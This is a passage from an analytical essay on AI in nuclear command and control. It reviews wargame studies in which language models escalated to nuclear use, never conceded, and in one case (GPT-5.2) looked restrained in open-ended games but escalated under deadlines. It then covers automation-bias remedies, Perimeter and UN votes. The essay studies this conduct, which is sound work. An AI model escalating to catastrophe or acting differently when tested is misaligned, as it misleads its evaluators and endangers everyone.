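Payne reports that 95% of the games involved tactical nuclear use. This figure is better read as an upper limit, because his category covers everything from a limited strike upwards, including two options that only threaten a strategic attack. The absence of concessions is striking however nuclear use is counted. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one.

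The rules of the game probably explain much of this. The side that escalated further in a turn gained territory, and a side with enough territory won the game. In one scenario, the models were told that success required "decisive nuclear action", and in another that "all options must be considered". Treating the exercise as a game to win was arguably a correct reading of these instructions.

GPT-5.2's behaviour is a better reason for concern. It was restrained in open-ended games and lost all of them, but in games with a deadline it escalated sharply and won 75%. A tester who had seen only the open-ended games would have judged it safe, yet a real missile warning comes with a very short deadline. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the time limit may not have caused all of the change.

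A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found less alarming results. It asked eight American and Chinese models multiple-choice questions about 151 situations written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. Different versions of each question, asked five times, produced about 380,000 answers. On the escalation questions, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so most often, at 1.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats were much more common, at 8% to 22%.

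The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Payne's two-player games averaged about 16 turns. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, almost half of such games would include it at least once. His scoring, his prompts and his counting of some threats as use could explain much of the remaining difference.

Jensen and colleagues' most important finding for a person in the loop is that the models' answers were unstable. All five runs of the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An adviser who asked once would see one confident answer with a short rationale and would not know that asking again might produce a different one. When advising North Korea, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers, compared with 10% when advising the United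 States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy. Gemini was the most consistent model but also chose nuclear use most often, so stable answers were not necessarily safer.

None of these studies can show how a system inside a real command would behave. Such a system would have its own instructions, documents and tools, and Jensen and colleagues say it would need separate testing. They had no human answers for comparison, so nobody knows whether experts would threaten nuclear use less often on the same questions. No human adviser or leader reviewed the models' choices before they took effect, so the results don't show whether people would have followed the advice. The rates of nuclear use are therefore poor forecasts. The shifts caused by a deadline, the choice of country or asking again are better evidence, because an officer who relied on these models would have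 to allow for all three.

### What would help the person judge better?

More time would probably help most, although there is little direct evidence. Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment relied more on advice in the harder rounds, but those rounds both limited the time and made the aircraft harder to see. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 are more persuasive evidence, because American officers needed several minutes to establish that the sensors had detected nothing. Extra minutes are only useful if new evidence arrives during them, such as the first radar reports. A government that installs faster software also has to decide how to use the time saved. It could give the President longer to deliberate, or it could plan for an even quicker launch.

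Some experimental evidence supports showing users how uncertain the software is. The West Point cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still in training, while the comparable civilians made almost no distinction. People with the right background therefore seem to use information about reliability. However, participants read a sentence about testing, not a probability, and a figure such as "98% confidence" can mislead if it leaves out how rare real attacks are. Kahn and colleagues also cite research showing that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. Showing the false-alarm rate and whether the confirming sensor is independent would be more useful. For a language model, the screen could show how much its answers vary when someone repeats the question.

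Because people have been found to grow careless with reliable machines, a natural remedy is to train officers on wrong outputs. Instructors would insert convincing errors into exercises, so that officers experience failures they might otherwise never see in their careers. The cadets' results fit this idea but do not test it, because the study did not assign anyone to such training. Instructors would also need to keep the exercises off the live network, since simulated data on a working warning system caused the 1979 false alarm.

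The case for separate sensor channels rests mainly on the arithmetic, which is strong. Kahn and colleagues add that, according to research on automation bias, the most effective designs encourage people to check a program's output independently. In practice, different teams could build one model for the satellites and another for the radars, using different training data, and the officer could look at both raw feeds. Asking the officer to record a judgement before seeing the model's output would also help to keep the two independent, though nobody seems to have tested this in a warning centre. However, two separate models may miss a faint attack that a combined model would detect.

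Logs are mainly useful for showing, over hundreds of alerts and exercises, whether officers are exercising judgement or just pressing a key. If they approved all of the last 50 planted errors, the human check is a formality. If they rejected 45 of them but also rejected half of the simulated real attacks, they trust the system too little. No published study shows that logging makes nuclear officers more careful, but without it a government could not tell which of the other remedies had worked.

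### Could AI improve a leader's judgement?

There is a good case that software could help an officer judge a warning. People are tired at three in the morning, they see what they expect to see, and they can dismiss a correct reading, as happened on the Vincennes. Software could also have helped Petrov. The positions of the sun and the satellites are predictable, so a program could have warned him that the conditions that night were right for a false reading. In seconds, a model could search old alarms for similar patterns or list what else should be visible if an attack were real, and the officer could check each point.

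Some AI tools give an officer more evidence to judge, whereas a model that delivers a verdict gives them less. Lin's five principles in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* can help distinguish the two. Uses are safer when the stakes are small, businesses already do something similar, people have time to review the output, success has a clear standard, and engineers can isolate a failure and limit the damage. Assessing an attack in progress fails nearly all of these tests. A tool that points out possible causes of a false alarm does better because the officer can check its suggestions, but it could still lead an officer to dismiss a real warning.

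Leaders could also use AI to practise. A president may take part in very few nuclear exercises, but software could simulate a new crisis every week in peacetime, when a bad decision harms nobody. Payne thinks simulation is a powerful tool for studying crises if researchers first establish where the models reason like people and where they don't. Kennedy and Khrushchev each made concessions to end the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but none of Payne's models ever made one. A president who had practised only against these models might not recognise a real offer to back down.

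## Are democracies in fact more cautious than other nuclear-armed states?

If accountability to voters, legislatures and courts makes leaders more cautious about AI, nuclear-armed democracies should behave differently from other nuclear powers. Five of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Britain, France, India and Israel) choose their governments in competitive elections. China, North Korea and Russia do not. Pakistan holds elections, but its army dominates nuclear policy, so it fits better with those three.

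The claim leads to four predictions:

1. Democracies should promise human control sooner than other states, and in more detail.
2. They should hand fewer of the steps between warning and launch to machines.
3. Their legislatures should have written limits into law.
4. They should be readier to support international rules. This prediction is the weakest, because leaders who answer to their own voters may not want to answer to foreign governments as well.

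In the table, "none known" means only that no public evidence has come to light.

| State | Public position on human control | Automation of launch | Domestic law on the subject | UN vote, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Human in the loop for informing and executing decisions | None known | Statement of policy, 2024 | No |
| Britain | Human political control "at all times" | None known | None known | No |
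| France | Joint promise with Britain and the United States | None known | None known | No |
| India | Humans would take decisions on nuclear use | None known | None known | Abstained |
| Israel | None; does not acknowledge having the weapons | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Pakistan | No promise specific to AI known | Unknown | None known | Abstained |
| China | Human control over the decision to use | Unknown | None known | Abstained |
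| Russia | The president decides; no promise specific to AI known | Perimeter, partly automatic; present condition uncertain | None known | No |
| North Korea | The leader decides, with an exception if his command is attacked | Unknown | Orders "automatic" retaliation, 2022 | No |

### How automatic is Perimeter?

The Soviet Union's Perimeter is the only partly automatic system for nuclear retaliation publicly known to have been built. The Soviets kept it secret, and most of the public evidence comes from former officers and weapon designers who talked to Western researchers after 1991. Their accounts broadly agree that the leadership had to switch the system on in a crisis. If it then detected the light, radiation and shock waves of nuclear explosions and could not reach the General Staff, duty officers in a bunker would gain the authority to launch. On their order, command rockets would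 fly across the country, broadcasting launch codes to the surviving missiles.

Machines assess the attack and relay the order, while people activate the system and decide whether to fire. The machines follow fixed rules, and there is no public evidence that Russia has added AI to them.

Soviet designers also considered a version without the officers, and by most accounts the leadership rejected it. If that is true, it counts against the claim that caution depends on elections, because these leaders faced no voters. However, the men who told the story had reason to present their work as responsible. It is also unclear how much the officers could have decided. They would have been underground and out of contact with their superiors, with evidence that their country was being destroyed and perhaps standing orders to fire.

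The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty, and a retired chief of staff of those forces said in 2018 that engineers had improved it. No outsider has confirmed either statement. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president, alluded to Perimeter by its nickname, the "dead hand", during a quarrel with Donald Trump on social media, and Trump responded by announcing that he had moved two submarines. Russian politicians now make threats with a system that the Soviet Union kept secret. That secrecy supports the former officers' claim that Perimeter was meant to calm their own leaders, since a secret system cannot deter an enemy.

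The United States built some similar components but did not combine them into a system like Perimeter. In the 1960s it installed sensors near cities and bases to detect nuclear explosions, and until 1991 it kept missiles that could broadcast launch orders. Eisenhower also authorised certain commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him. This only roughly fits the argument that governments which trust their officers need machines less, because Perimeter also ultimately depended on trusted officers.

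Russia is also developing Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo designed to carry a nuclear warhead. An American diplomat complained that Russia had tested it while a UN committee was discussing disarmament in autumn 2025, according to the machine-generated transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). A torpedo that travels for days must navigate by itself, but there is no public evidence that Poseidon can choose a target or begin an attack without orders.

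### North Korea's law on retaliation

In September 2022 North Korea's parliament passed a law on nuclear forces that gives Kim Jong Un "all decisive powers" over the weapons. The only exception is if an enemy attack endangers the command system, in which case "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance.

The law does not mention computers, so "automatically" could refer to a system like Perimeter or to officers with standing orders to fire if they lose contact with Kim. The second reading is more likely, because North Korea has no known warning satellites and probably few sensors that could reliably detect an attack on its command. In 2024, state media reported an exercise of a "nuclear trigger" command system but did not say how much of the system was automated.

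North Korea's law sets a looser condition for retaliation than Perimeter did. Perimeter required nuclear explosions and a loss of contact, whereas the law requires only an attack that endangers the command system, so a conventional missile aimed at Kim's headquarters might be enough. The law may be partly a bluff, meant to deter South Korea from carrying out its public plans to strike the North's leaders in a war. Even so, it is the opposite of what the United States, Britain and France have promised. It also shows that a law is not necessarily a sign of legislative restraint, since North Korea's parliament approves whatever Kim wants.

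### China, India, Pakistan and Israel

China is the clearest exception to a simple division between cautious democracies and less cautious dictatorships. It has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and in 2024 Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans should control the decision to use them. For decades China kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles, so a computer could have launched few nuclear weapons quickly.

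China's posture is changing, however. The Pentagon believes that China is preparing to launch on warning of an attack, and reported in 2025 that Chinese satellites could alert a command centre within three or four minutes of a missile's launch. China has also built hundreds of new silos. It increasingly has the vulnerable missiles and short decision times that make faster software attractive in the United States. Xi's promise would not prevent China from using AI to assess warnings of an attack.

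Under India's 2003 doctrine, only the civilian political leadership may authorise nuclear retaliation, through a council chaired by the prime minister. According to the United Nations transcript, India told the UN committee in November 2025 that humans would make decisions to use nuclear weapons. Its delegate added that AI might improve nuclear command and that governments should not stigmatise a whole technology. Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India’s Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, finds the same conviction about human judgement in India's 2026 statement to the Conference on Disarmament. India's position is broadly that of the three Western powers, though India has published less about how it would apply that position.

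In Pakistan, the prime minister chairs the body that controls nuclear weapons, but the army runs the organisation that manages them. A constitutional amendment in November 2025 strengthened the army's position by reserving a new strategic command for one of its officers. Pakistan does not rule out using nuclear weapons first, and some analysts fear, because of its short-range missiles, that it would hand control to field commanders in a war. Pakistani officials insist that control would stay centralised. As far as outsiders know, neither arrangement involves AI.

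Israel poses a different problem for the theory. It has elections, a combative press and powerful courts, but it neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so voters cannot hold a government to a promise about them. In conventional war, Israel has adopted AI quickly. Israeli journalists reported in 2024 that officers had approved some computer-suggested targets in Gaza after about 20 seconds, which the army disputed. Israel's use of AI in conventional war is a reason to doubt that democracy by itself makes armed forces slow to trust software, though it is not evidence about nuclear weapons.

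### What resolution 80/23 demanded

Votes at the United Nations give the most direct comparison, because all nine governments had to respond to the same text. Mexico proposed the first General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, which the Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It is not legally binding. Under the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the Assembly:

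1. demands that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons;
2. urges nuclear-weapon states that have not done so to publish policies "affirming and operationalizing" that control, to rule out systems that initiate nuclear use by themselves, and to inform other states voluntarily about how they carry this out;
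3. calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures;
4. puts the subject on the agenda for its session in autumn 2026.

The first demand goes further than the agreement between Biden and Xi because it covers the whole command system, not just the decision to fire. It also leaves out the word "critical", which limits the three Western powers' joint promise. But "oversight" might permit a system that acts by itself while a person watches, and nothing in the four paragraphs prohibits AI in warning or planning.

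In the second paragraph, the Assembly asked for more than the Western powers had provided. To "operationalise" their promise, those powers would have to define which actions are critical, though they could keep technical details secret.

### Who voted against it, and why

The nine opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). China, India and Pakistan abstained. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. Four of the five nuclear-armed democracies voted no, compared with two of the four other nuclear-armed states.

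In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), Britain, France and the United States objected that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, and they repeated their joint promise of 2022. The Trump administration therefore endorsed that promise on 31 October 2025, seven months before its report to the NPT conference.

Their objection is partly fair. The Assembly acknowledged that AI might help with nuclear disarmament, such as by verifying it, but did not mention better warning or protection against cyberattack. Switzerland, which voted in favour, also thought the text could have explained better how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, and that one paragraph confused general digital risks with those specific to AI. But none of the text's demands would have stopped the three governments from pursuing these benefits under human control, so the omission seems a weak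 reason to vote no when they could have abstained.

Russia gave a different reason, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Russia thought the Assembly was premature in discussing the subject before the nuclear powers had done so among themselves. China abstained, though its reasoning resembled that of the Western powers. Pakistan complained that the text covered only command systems and ignored other risks from combining AI with nuclear weapons. It also wanted recognition that nuclear states differ in how they manage these systems and how much they disclose.

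RSIS suspects that the nuclear powers wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. This is a plausible explanation for the Western vote, since those three governments had already accepted most of the principle. They were willing to make the commitment in their own words, but not to have the Assembly demand it of them. Egypt's delegate said that Mexico had made the text much less ambitious in order to win wider agreement, and regretted that the nuclear states had still not supported it.

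The United States was blunter about a second resolution, on military AI in general. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes its delegation's fear of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi also voting against it. Britain and France did not oppose it or abstain. The resolution led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the talks as the first such gathering under UN auspices.

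### How the allies voted

The UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) records each state's committee vote on the draft nuclear resolution, which passed by 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions. All 29 NATO members without nuclear weapons of their own abstained, as did Japan and South Korea, and these allies account for 31 of the 44 abstentions. Australia, which also relies on American nuclear protection, voted in favour.

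Votes on separate paragraphs show more disagreement. South Korea voted against a passage about technical weaknesses in AI, such as malfunctions and false outputs, while Pakistan supported it. Belgium, Canada and Japan voted to keep the subject on the agenda but abstained on the resolution as a whole. Japan said it valued Mexico's efforts but wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities.

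Democracies without nuclear weapons or an American guarantee often voted in favour, including Austria, Brazil, Ireland and New Zealand, but so did Cuba and Iran. Whether a state had nuclear weapons, or relied on an ally's, therefore predicted its vote much better than whether it held elections.

Democracies do not oppose all international rules on nuclear weapons. In October 2026 a UN committee approved Japan's yearly resolution on abolishing them, with 150 states in favour. China, Russia and North Korea voted against it, while the United States and France abstained, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). How governments rank depends a good deal on which text is used to compare them.

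The subject was on the agenda of the autumn 2026 session, but as of December 2026 there was no public report of a vote on a successor to resolution 80/23. That month, the 75 states that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for the weapons to be kept under human control because of the risks of AI. Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* notes that the nuclear powers did not attend.

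### The summits on responsible military AI

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) offer a test that met less Western resistance, because the Netherlands and South Korea started them and Western governments helped shape the results. At the 2024 Seoul summit, about 60 states, including the United States, Britain and France, endorsed the Blueprint for Action, which includes a clause on human control of nuclear decisions. China attended but did not endorse it. Pakistan reportedly did, India and Israel do not seem to have, and the organisers had not invited Russia.

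This pattern fit the theory's prediction, but it did not last. At the next summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating states endorsed the outcome document. Britain, France, Germany, Canada and South Korea were among the 35. The United States and China declined.

US voters had elected a president who wanted fewer international restraints on AI, which did not make the country less democratic in the relevant sense. Elections let citizens punish recklessness, but they can also bring in a government that sees restraint as the greater danger.

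### Submarines, distance and fear

Differences in military position might explain much of the apparent caution. Britain keeps all of its deployed warheads on submarines, and France and the United States keep most of theirs there, so all three can safely promise that humans will take their time. But secure weapons cannot be the whole explanation, because the Soviet Union had missile submarines and mobile missiles when it built Perimeter. It seems to have worried less about losing its missiles than about losing the people and radio links needed to fire them.

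Geography explains surprisingly little. India and Pakistan have traditionally kept their weapons unready in peacetime, although one might expect them to have the strongest demand for automation because their missiles could reach each other's capitals in well under ten minutes. This practice may not last, because India now sends nuclear missiles to sea and both countries have been developing missiles they could fire sooner.

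Warning technology affects which tasks a state can automate. A state without satellites cannot use AI to interpret satellite warnings, and may find it easier to plan for retaliation after the first explosions. The United States has so many sensors that its officers cannot read all the data, which gives it unusually strong reasons to put AI into its warning network. If caution were measured by how little AI a state uses around nuclear command, North Korea might seem more cautious than the United States simply because North Korea is poor.

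Fear of a first strike explains more of the record. Soviet leaders worried that American missiles stationed in West Germany from late 1983 could reach Moscow in about ten minutes, and Perimeter entered service in 1985. The threat had changed in those years without any change in the Soviet system of government. But work on Perimeter began in the 1970s, so those missiles cannot be its only cause. North Korea's law also fits this explanation, since the country's enemies talk openly about killing its leader.

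The fear that an attack could paralyse a state by killing its leader may depend partly on the country's political system. The United States has a long, published line of succession, so killing the president would not leave the country without a lawful leader. A dictator who has weakened every possible successor has more reason to fear this. Democracy could therefore reduce the appeal of automatic retaliation even if voters never think about AI.

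### Restraint that nobody can see

Democracies also publish more, so both their caution and their mistakes are easier to find. Americans can read their government's promises, the questions senators asked and the declassified records of false alarms. Chinese planners may have rejected a proposal like Lowther and McGiffin's years ago without making it public. Outsiders learnt of Perimeter mainly because the Soviet Union collapsed and some of its officers talked about it.

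Suppose all nine states were equally determined to keep humans in control, but each democracy had an 80% chance of saying so publicly and each of the others had a 25% chance. On average, four of the five democracies and one of the other four states would make a public promise. This matches the table, in which four democracies (the United States, Britain, France and India) and China have said that humans will decide.

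Openness still has some value of its own, because a dictator can abandon an unpublished policy without explaining himself to anyone. It is reasonable to credit democracies with making their restraint easier to check, but not to assume that they are more restrained.

### What nine cases can show

Even the difference in promises could be a coincidence. If five promises fell at random among nine states, the chance that at least four would come from the five democracies is

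[C(5,4) × C(4,1) + C(5,5) × C(4,0)] ÷ C(9,5) = 21 ÷ 126 ≈ 17%

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This is about the chance of rolling a six with one die.

The result also depends on debatable choices about how to count and classify states. If Britain, France and the United States are treated as a single case because they wrote their main promise together, the chance of a result this lopsided rises to about 37%. Some political scientists no longer classify India as a full democracy. Moving it to the other group, while counting the three Western powers separately, gives a chance of about 36%. The nine states are all the nuclear-armed states, not a random sample, so these figures measure only how easily chance could produce the pattern.

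A few cases can still disprove generalizations. China has promised human control and Israel has not, so such promises are neither unique to democracies nor universal among them. The vote on resolution 80/23 shows that nuclear-armed democracies do not reliably support international rules on the subject. But nine cases are too few to separate the effect of elections from those of wealth, alliances, submarines and secrecy, because these differ along with the political system. The cases provide even less evidence about deployed AI, since most of the relevant entries in the table are "none known" or "unknown".

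Evidence from within a single country is more useful. In the United States, senators' objections to automatic missile defence in 1984 led to a legal requirement for a human decision in 1987. Democratic institutions produced that restriction, although the weapons did not yet exist. The equivalent evidence for AI would be a record of an elected leader rejecting a useful nuclear system because voters, legislators or judges would object, but no government has published one.
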